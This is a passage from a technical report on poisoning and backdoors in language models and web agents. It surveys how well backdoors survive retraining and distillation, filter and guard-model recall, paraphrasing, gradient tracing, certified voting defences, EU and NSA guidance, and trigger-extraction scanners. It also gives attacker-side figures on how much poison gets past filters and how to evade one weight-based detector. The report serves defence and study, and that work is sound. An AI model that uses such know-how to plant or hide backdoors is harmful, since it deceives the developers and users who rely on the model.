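| Method | Model size | At release | After first round | After second round |
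|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Rare words | 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen wording | 1 billion | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Chosen wording | 1.5 billion | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Edited weights | 1 billion | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Edited weights | 1.5 billion | 53% | 54% | 52% |

Cui and colleagues put the loss in backdoor effectiveness at 50% to 70% after several rounds of fine-tuning, but the results varied widely. Two backdoors almost disappeared, while the one made by editing the model's weights still worked about half the time throughout. One backdoor's success rate fell to 4% and then rose to 17% during training on clean data, so a developer who tests only once might wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

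The experiment also shows that gradients only partly explain why a backdoor persists. For the rare-word trigger in the smallest model, Cui and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.20 between the gradients of the clean and poisoned tasks. The simple formula predicts that a positive value helps the backdoor, yet the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the first round. They measured the gradients only in the model's final layer, and gradients change as training continues. The formula also describes a single small step, so its prediction may not hold over thousands of steps.

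Cui and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who prepares for later training can build a much more durable backdoor. Results from common backdoors may therefore understate how well a skilled attacker's backdoor would survive. Developers can also try to remove backdoors deliberately instead of relying on ordinary training. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that the first step of one such method erased about 56% of them.

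### Whether larger models hold on to poison longer

Two of the studies seem to disagree about whether backdoors survive further training better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning left about 40% of a planted brand preference in their smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest. In the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, the attack success rate after all post-training was 13.1% for the smallest and 92.7% for the largest.

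These figures measure different things. The models that Graf and colleagues trained were about equally biased before fine-tuning, so differences afterward reflect how much of that bias each one kept. Hu and colleagues couldn't make that comparison, because their backdoor didn't fully show until fine-tuning had taught the models the agent's answer format. Their larger models may have learned the backdoor better but lost no less of it than the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

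The type of behaviour could also matter. A preference between brands needs no trigger and affects how the model answers ordinary questions, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may overwrite it. A larger model may generalise further from those conversations and so correct more of the preference. A backdoor activates only in a situation that fine-tuning never covers, and a larger model may be better at keeping that situation separate from others. This would explain both trends, but neither team tested it.

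The two studies also differ in the amount of training. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, whereas the other study trained its larger models on more clean text and more poisoned text. The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap.

Other studies give mixed results on how model size affects persistence. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear increase in persistence with size for only one of their four attacks. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the medium-sized model retained the most of the planted behavior. A fair test would plant the same bias and the same backdoor in models of several sizes, then measure both immediately and again after identical clean training. Until someone does this, neither trend can safely be used to predict what happens in a commercial model many times larger.

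### Poison that stays in the data

Training a new model from scratch discards the old weights, along with any backdoor in them. But if the developer reuses the same data, the new model is as likely to learn the backdoor as the old one was. When Boisvert and colleagues trained four sizes of model on equally poisoned data, all four learned to leak data, so moving to a bigger base model would not have prevented this.

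Poisoned text can stay in a training corpus long after it has been removed from the web. Common Crawl's copies of a page still contain a malicious comment after the website owner deletes it, and old Wikipedia snapshots still contain errors after editors correct the article. Several developers may train on the same archive, so one planted page could affect models from different companies, and each company would have to find it separately.

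In Chrome, for example, a new adapter for Gemini Nano could have the same backdoor as the previous one if Google trained both on the same poisoned examples.

Adding more clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the corpus. A new version could still lose the backdoor, because developers often change their filters and a new filter may happen to remove some of the poisoned documents. If an attacker got 250 documents into the old corpus and the new filters removed 60% of them, 100 would remain, which was too few for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker who had planted 2,500 would still have 1,000 after the same filtering.

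### Models built from other models

Developers often build new models from weights that someone else trained. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Zhan and colleagues, Cursor added more pretraining, a short period of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. Researchers have turned Llama models into web agents in a similar way. There is no sign that either base model contains a backdoor, but if one did, every product built on it would start with that backdoor.

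How much of the backdoor remained would depend on each company's later training. The results from agents suggest that a short period of fine-tuning might leave much of it in place, and that reinforcement learning that rewards only finished tasks would do little to remove what remained. A browser maker could also build several versions from the same pretrained model and repeat only the post-training. If the poison had entered during pretraining, each version would carry the backdoor even if the post-training data was clean.

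A model can also learn from another through distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs without taking over its weights. In the tests in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and existing backdoors did not reliably transfer. The likely reason is that the teacher never displays the backdoor behaviour if the distillation text doesn't contain the trigger, so the student can't learn it. The absence of the trigger also protects backdoors from clean training. Backdoors designed to survive distillation transferred more reliably, with attack success rates of up to about 60% in the student.

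Distillation is less likely than reusing weights to carry an ordinary backdoor into a small on-device model. The main exceptions are when the trigger appears in the distillation text, and when the teacher and student started from the same weights, in which case subliminal learning can pass on a trait through unrelated data.

Browsing records are riskier when the trigger is something common, such as a brand name. If a maker uses its current agent as the teacher for the next one, the agent will sometimes meet the trigger while collecting records and perform the malicious action. No one has to hide instructions on a page for this to happen. Suppose the brand appears in 1% of a collection of 54,000 steps, and the backdoor works 90% of the time. The records would then contain

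$$54{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 = 486$$

poisoned steps, slightly more than the 454 that gave Boisvert and colleagues a reliable backdoor in a collection of similar size. A judge that checks only task success would remove few of them. With a rare trigger that never appears on the pages the teacher visits, the records would contain no malicious actions at all, and a student that began from different weights would probably be free of the backdoor.

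## Screening and tracing training data

Retraining a model on the same data may reproduce its backdoor, so a lasting repair requires finding the poisoned documents or browsing records. Developers already filter their data heavily, but mostly for poor writing, repetition and unsafe content, and well-written poisoned text may have none of these problems.

### How accurate a filter must be

A filter's recall, $r$, is the share of poisoned documents it catches. Its false-alarm rate, $f$, is the share of clean documents it flags by mistake. If $M$ poisoned and $N$ clean documents reach the filter, then

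$$\text{poisoned documents missed} = M(1-r), \qquad \text{clean documents flagged} = Nf$$

Suppose 2,500 poisoned documents are mixed into a training set of 5 billion. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so the developer wants to miss no more than 100, which requires a recall of 96%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter would also flag 5 million clean documents, and only about one flagged document in 2,100 would be poisoned. Reviewing each flagged document for 30 seconds would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. To flag only 10,000 documents, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.5 in a million.

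The developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of a corpus hardly matters, since the usual quality filters reject far more than that. But the loss would do more damage if the pages flagged by mistake were mostly of one kind. For example, a filter that deleted most instructions for installing software would leave the model worse at that subject.

An attacker can also compensate for a good filter by planting more poison. The table shows how many comments an attacker would have to plant to get 250 documents past filters of different recall, based on Graf and colleagues' estimate of how often a planted comment reaches a corpus.

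| Recall of the poison filter | Documents that must reach it | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 250 | 6,500 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 65,000 |
| 99% | 25,000 | 650,000 |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 6.5 million |

Each time filtering cuts the share of poison that gets through by a factor of ten, the attacker has to plant ten times as many documents, and a campaign of several million comments would be hard to hide. But the figures in the table are correct only if each document has the same chance of being caught. Documents written in the same style tend to pass or fail together, so a filter that catches 99% of the poison in tests might completely miss poison written in a new style.

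Browsing records are easier to screen because there are fewer of them. In a collection of 54,000 steps, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 540 false alarms, which one person could check in a few days. The remaining difficulty is recall, the share of poisoned steps that the screening catches.

### Four guard models and the poisoned records

Boisvert and colleagues tested four guard models, language models trained to flag unsafe content, on their poisoned browsing records. The table gives the results for the web data. "Direct" means the attacker supplied the poisoned records, and "environment" means hidden instructions on a page misled the teacher model.

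| Guard model | Direct: caught | Direct: false alarms | Environment: caught | Environment: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 69.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

On the directly poisoned records, GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest recall, but it flagged an even larger share of the clean records, so a record it flagged was slightly less likely than average to be poisoned. AprielGuard flagged poisoned records about five times as often as clean ones. If 1% of a collection were poisoned, about 5% of the records AprielGuard flagged would be poisoned, but it would still miss nearly 97% of the poisoned records.

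AprielGuard did much better on the environment-poisoned records than on the directly poisoned ones, probably because the environment-poisoned records still contained the injected instructions. The directly poisoned records contained only a harmless-looking passage and an action. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing in the environment-poisoned records, so Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instructions also misled some of the guards.

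AprielGuard's recall of 69.3% was not enough. A filter would have to catch about 82% of the collection's 1,242 poisoned steps to leave no more than 225, the smallest number that had any effect in the direct poisoning test. By the paper's count, 372 would remain after AprielGuard (a recall of exactly 69.3% would leave 381). Both numbers are below the 454 that gave a reliable backdoor, so the filter might have weakened the attack without stopping it. The team did not retrain a model on the filtered records to test this.

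Filtering could have made the tool-use data worse. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 20.8% of the environment-poisoned samples, leaving 158 of 200. It also flagged 50.3% of the clean samples because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer-service conversations normally contain. Deleting every flagged sample would raise the poisoned share of the data from 5% to nearly 8%. In the direct test, 100 poisoned samples had been enough for a 97.1% attack success rate.

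Boisvert and colleagues blame these failures on guards that judge each step in isolation. They argue that a useful detector would have to compare each action with the user's goal and the rest of the record, because sending a customer's details to a web address can be part of the job or a theft, depending on what the user asked for.

A simpler check might have caught this attack. All the leaks used an address chosen by the attacker, so a developer who counted how often each outside address appeared in the records would have had a good chance of noticing it. The study doesn't report trying this. The check would not find a backdoor that made the agent click on the wrong water filter in a legitimate shop.

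### Poison that looks harmless on its own

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning it behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend.

A developer might train a small test model on a suspicious batch of data to see what the model learns, rather than rely on how the data looks. Clarke and colleagues' experiments on clean data show how this test can mislead. The researchers told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for 5,000 requests that all contained the same first name. The lists contained no German words, so a filter that checked their text would not have flagged them.

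A student model fine-tuned on these 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 lists that the same underlying model had written without the German instruction, in reply to requests that contained other names or no name. A new student trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that contained the original name and to none that contained other names. A student trained on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still answered in English, so longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

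When the team kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied how many were poisoned, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, with 30% of the lists poisoned. It disappeared when all the lists were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of the effect. Let $n_p$ be the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The share of the hidden behaviour that the student shows when it meets the trigger is

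$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% once 100,000 closely matched clean ones are added. With unrelated clean data, $q$ is 0 and the result stays at 3%. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the similarity to the measured 0% and 72% isn't an independent test of the formula.

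The effect also appeared with other kinds of data. In one experiment, the poison was bird names that were common in the 19th century but are no longer used. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of a model's answers to the trigger name sounded as if they came from that century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% for one model and 77.3% for another.

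The experiments were small: apart from a simple image classifier, the team used two open models with 8 and 4 billion parameters and almost always trained adapters instead of all the weights. When they did train all the weights of the smaller model on the number lists, the backdoor usually appeared and then vanished later in training. They did not test pretraining. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data, no backdoor appeared, which suggests that the effect may be weaker in a varied web corpus. A collection of browsing records seems more exposed, because clean and poisoned records share a task and format.

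A developer can reduce the problem by testing a suspicious batch together with the data it will join. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a template or tag that appears in only one supplier's examples. They haven't tested this as a defence, but when they deleted the names from all the number lists, the German answers stopped in all nine versions of the experiment.

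### Checks on where text came from

A developer can sometimes judge a document by its source and history when the text shows no sign of poisoning. Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and what was done to it. For a web page, it might include the address, the time of each crawl, the hash of the downloaded file and the filters the file passed. For a browsing record, it might include the sites visited and the version of the teacher model.

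Hashes can show whether anyone has altered browsing records since collection, but they can't reveal poison that was there from the start.

For ordinary web pages, Graf and colleagues propose comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk. A developer could go further and use only comments that appear in two crawls a month apart. This would exclude any spam that a moderator deleted between the crawls, but also the newest discussions. It would help little on an abandoned blog, where a planted comment may stay for years.

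Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If the developer keeps only one in ten of these pages, an attacker who depends on them needs ten times as many. A stricter version would filter comments separately from the main text or drop them. This would close the route that the researchers measured, but an attacker could still publish whole pages, and the model would lose useful answers found in comments.

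Changing WordPress's default comment settings could also protect many sites whose owners never think about AI training. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments in the researchers' sample and on 79% of those that accept comments without an account. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments in their test installations.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, can miss an attacker who posts the same message thousands of times. In the study, a filter that compared whole documents made no difference to how much poison survived. Each comment sat below a different article, so the documents differed even when the comments were similar. Comparing individual paragraphs should catch exact copies, but an attacker can have a language model reword every comment.

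### What rewriting removes

Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting web text before training affects data poisoning. They split pages into passages of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. They used 257 to 310 poisoned pages of each type.

| Type of poison | What the team looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
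| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| One brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing training data destroys poison that depends on exact wording but leaves most poison that depends on meaning. To make up for the loss, an attacker would need about 83 times as many gibberish pages, but only about one and a half times as many pages with a false claim. Most of the harmful answers survived paraphrasing but lost their trigger phrase, so they could no longer create a backdoor tied to that phrase, though they might still make the model less safe in general.

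Rewriting and filters that look for strange strings both work best on the same artificial kind of poison, so combining them helps less than one might hope. Rewriting also sends the whole corpus through a single model, which could spread any bias it has to pages that nobody had poisoned.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

A developer who has seen a model misbehave can work backwards from the output to the training data, sometimes with just a text search. For example, if an agent tries to download a script from an unfamiliar address, the developer can search the corpus for documents that mention that address.

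Where there is no distinctive text to search for, the developer can score each training example $x$ by how well its gradient matches that of the bad output,

$$s(x) = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{bad output}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_x$$

and inspect those with the highest scores. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies this idea to models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure program code. It compares compressed versions of the gradients, called embeddings, to test whether harmful answers on other subjects can be linked to the code examples responsible.

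Gradients have to be compressed because each one has a number for every weight in the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing each number in two bytes takes 16 GB per example, or 864 TB for a collection of 54,000 browsing steps. A pretraining corpus has billions of documents, so a developer would first have to narrow the search by other means.

This approach might find some poison that a human reviewer can't see. The altered screenshots that Wang and colleagues used as poison should score highly because their gradients match that of a harmful example, although nobody seems to have tested this. Because the method scores each example separately, it is less suited to finding the poisoned examples that Clarke and colleagues studied, which had no effect until clean ones were added.

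Good provenance records help developers remove suspect data, but only after someone notices a bad output. If a developer traces one poisoned step to a particular shop's website, they can use the records to find every other step collected there and delete them all before retraining.

### Guarantees from voting

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data without trying to identify it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so each poisoned example that an attacker adds lands in one part and can change at most one vote.

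Suppose 1,000 models vote on which filter to buy, and 700 choose A while 300 choose B. An attacker has to switch 200 votes to produce a tie, so fewer than 200 added examples can't change the result. Exactly 200 can't change it either if the rule for ties favours A. More generally, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the number of added or removed examples that the result can withstand is

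$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

or one fewer when the gap is even and a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so 700 to 300 protects against about 100 alterations.

This is a certified defence, because the guarantee follows from arithmetic and holds for any poison, however it is designed. The developer doesn't need to start with clean data. If 150 of the examples were poisoned, the 700 to 300 result proves that A would still have won without them, but not that A is the right choice. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

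The protection depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result against more than 500 added images when the models recognised handwritten digits, but only nine when they classified small photographs of animals and vehicles. The harder task takes more examples to learn, so splitting the data does more damage. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this limit is hard to raise. If its conjecture is correct, voting with the most data-efficient training method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

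### Why language models don't vote

Generated text is harder to certify than a label because changing one early token changes the context for every later token. Two models may also split the vote by giving the same advice in different words.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by separating two guarantees. Stability means an attacker can't change the output, and validity means an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. In the example with 1,000 models, if no model voted for a fraudulent filter C, an attacker would need about 200 poisoned examples to overturn A's lead over B, but about 350 to make C win.

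Researchers tested the method on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and trained an adapter on each, all for the same 1-billion-parameter base model. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool. The voting agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model without fine-tuning.

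Running the 500 adapters one after another on a single graphics chip raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the agent about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

Guarantees for free text were much weaker. With 20 models and ordinary voting, one poisoned example could not change the first six or so tokens of an answer, on average. Against nine poisoned examples, the guarantee covered half a token or less. Voting helped more in practice than these guarantees suggest. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen name, the attack's worst-case success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% with voting.

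Applying this to pretraining would be far less practical. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents needs a lead of at least 500 votes, so the developer might split the corpus into 1,000 parts and train a model on each. If the corpus had 10 trillion tokens, each model would get 10 billion, which suits a model of about 500 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. That is smaller than the smallest model Souly and colleagues trained. The provider would also have to run all 1,000 models for every token of every answer, and an attacker with 2,500 documents would exceed the guarantee.

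Voting among adapters takes much less computation but protects only against poisoned fine-tuning data. If the shared base model already had a backdoor from pretraining, all 500 versions could vote for the same malicious output.

### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published the main official guidance on this subject on 22 May 2025, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, the Australian Signals Directorate and other partners (NSA, 2025). It covers three risks: data supplied from outside, deliberately poisoned data, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually diverges from its training data. It recommends encryption, digital signatures, secure storage and tracking the provenance of data.

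These measures would make a dataset harder to tamper with after collection and problems easier to trace, but a signed dataset can still be poisoned. The guidance is not binding. Its ten recommendations are mainly for government agencies and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), so makers of consumer browsers are not its main audience.

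Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The article does not specify a minimum recall for filters or a maximum number of poisoned documents.

The duty does not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk systems days before they were due to start, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU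 agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The high-risk category covers uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and border control. A browser assistant that summarises pages or buys water filters would not normally belong to it, but an agent that screens job applicants for an employer might.

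## Testing a finished model for backdoors, and removing them

A developer who can't find the poison in the training data can still examine the trained model. The usual way to do this is to give the model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers, but a backdoored model answers like a clean one unless a task happens to contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of realistic tasks, a test with $N$ tasks includes it at least once with probability

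$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a backdoor's trigger is a brand name that comes up in one shopping task in 100,000, a test with 2,000 tasks has about a 2% chance of including it. Even then, someone would have to notice that the agent had bought the wrong product. Guessing triggers doesn't help much either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoored models' average scores on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of clean models' scores. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, changed by up to 10 points, which might serve as a warning. But the researchers could see the change only because they had trained a clean version of each model for comparison.

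### Extracting the trigger from the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without guessing the trigger. It exploits the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner works in four steps and needs the model's files, but no training data, clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

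To draw out memorised text, the scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, so the model generates the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often output whole poisoned training examples, including the trigger. For backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed phrase, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model family. For backdoors that made it write insecure code, the averages were 42% and 51% in the two families tested.

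The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring the fragments.** The scanner puts each fragment $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

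where $P$ is the set of prompts and the Greek letters are weights for the three terms. The first term concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second term measures how unpredictable the output is, since a trigger usually narrows the range of possible answers. The third measures how likely the model still is to write what it would have written without the fragment. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest totals.

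The scanner adds each of the ten best candidate fragments to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a fragment makes the model's answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this on 41 models with backdoors that made them repeat a fixed hostile phrase. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In three of the five failures, the scoring step scored pieces of the hostile phrase higher than the trigger. In the other two, the list of fragments did not include the trigger.

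The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

The team also tested six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. Because this code varies between answers, the last step used a program that detects security flaws. A model was flagged if a fragment more than doubled its rate of insecure code. The test caught five of the six. The search for fragments assumes nothing about the backdoor's purpose, but this last step works only if the tester already suspects insecure code. A browser maker would need an equivalent check for bad purchases or leaked data. The 13 clean models went through only the fixed-phrase test, so the false-alarm rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

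The scanner may also do worse on models poisoned through the web. In the fixed-phrase experiments, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which made them easier for a model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports the same kind of extraction on a different model, where about 5% of the examples contained the trigger. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. Microsoft also says it has not tested the scanner on models that handle images, which would include agents that read screenshots.

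### No false alarms among 13 models

A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5.5% of the time, since $(1-0.2)^{13} \approx 0.055$. Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of around 20%, although the true rate may be much lower.

This matters because poisoned models are presumably rare. If a share $\pi$ of all models is poisoned and the scanner catches a share $d$ of them, the chance that a flagged model really is poisoned is

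$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose someone scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned. A scanner that detects 88% of poisoned models will catch about nine of them. If its false-alarm rate is 20%, it will also flag 198 of the 990 clean models, so about 96% of its alarms will be false. The table shows how the chance that a flagged model is poisoned depends on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | If 1 in 100 models is poisoned | If 1 in 1,000 is poisoned |
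|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% |

The team would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

However, false alarms from this scanner are fairly easy to investigate because it also reports the suspected trigger. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. If that had raised an alarm, a person could probably have dismissed it within minutes by trying the phrase on a few more questions. Checking alarms by hand is much more practical for a browser maker with one model than for a site that hosts millions.

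Some scanners err in the other direction and flag every model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a tool that labelled four of five altered models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was always correct in this small sample, but a company that approved only models with no warning would have had none to use.

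### Triggers that are subjects or tasks

A scanner that looks for a fixed string may miss a backdoor that responds to a subject. Some of the *ToxScreen* models became hostile whenever a particular celebrity came up, however the user referred to that person. Others gave harmful answers when a prompt mentioned a certain US politician. They did the same up to 97% of the time for other politicians who never appeared in the poisoned data. A tester might therefore detect a backdoor tied to one brand by trying its competitors, though the experiment didn't include brands.

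Hughes and colleagues also tested how well a defender who knew which bad behaviour to look for could find a trigger. Three methods that automatically search for suspicious input never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are other strings that made the model misbehave and that also work on many models without a backdoor.

Trying about 24,000 random tokens one at a time worked better. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger was meant to go, so the test shows only that a defender could recognise the trigger if they tried it in the right place. Some models were also so easy to jailbreak that the trigger didn't stand out. In one, more than half of the random tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time.

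Poisoning can also affect a whole task without any trigger, for example by making a model recommend one brand whenever it writes a product comparison. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports that Microsoft's released scanner flagged none of 18 models poisoned this way, which is unsurprising because the scanner looks for triggers. However, it also extracted nothing from two models that had working triggers.

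Sun and colleagues propose comparing a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Their method first gives both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. It then takes the three tasks with the largest differences, collects answers from both models, and looks for words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never occur in the base model's. If a new phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task, the method reports poisoning.

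This method needs only the models' outputs and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the team found that it worked on many of the 216 poisoned models they tested. But its 60% threshold would miss a subtler bias, such as one that favoured a brand in a third of recommendations. It also compares the models on words that the fine-tuned model uses and the base model doesn't, so it may miss a preference for a well-known brand that the base model sometimes mentions.

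### Comparing weights and activations

A tester with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to see exactly what fine-tuning changed:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that reduces these changes to a few main directions. The method runs clean examples through the model and records how strongly the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) line up with each direction. It flags later inputs whose activations line up more or less strongly than the normal range.

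When Boisvert and colleagues tried this on their backdoored agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. They blame the clean examples used to set the normal range. In the customer-service test, most of these were general tool-use conversations, which made ordinary airline bookings look abnormal. The web examples came from the same simulated sites as the test tasks, but from a different collection of records. Representative examples would be even harder to find for a browser agent, which visits far more varied pages. The method did much better in its original tests, where, according to Khilar, it flagged 56% to 100% of prompts that set off a backdoor, with at most 1% false alarms.

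Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses the same subtraction to identify part of the trigger without running the suspicious model. For each token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the changes in the early layers respond to that token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its average $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ across about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base:

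$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the token with the highest $z_v$ belonged to the trigger. The models had well under a billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the method may not work on a commercial model. An attacker who knew about the method could also defeat it by penalising high $z_v$ scores during training, without weakening the backdoor. But the attacker would need control of the training process, which someone who only plants text on the web doesn't have.

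The activation-matching method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose doesn't need the suspicious model's own base. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspicious model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because the prompts don't include the trigger. The score for a new prompt $x$ is the remaining gap between the two models, added up over their layers:

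$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \left\lVert h_\ell^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

One backdoor was triggered by obsessive praise of Harry Potter. Prompts with the trigger scored 40 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, and prompts close to the trigger scored about three above. The second result is more useful in practice because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to try something near it than to hit it exactly.

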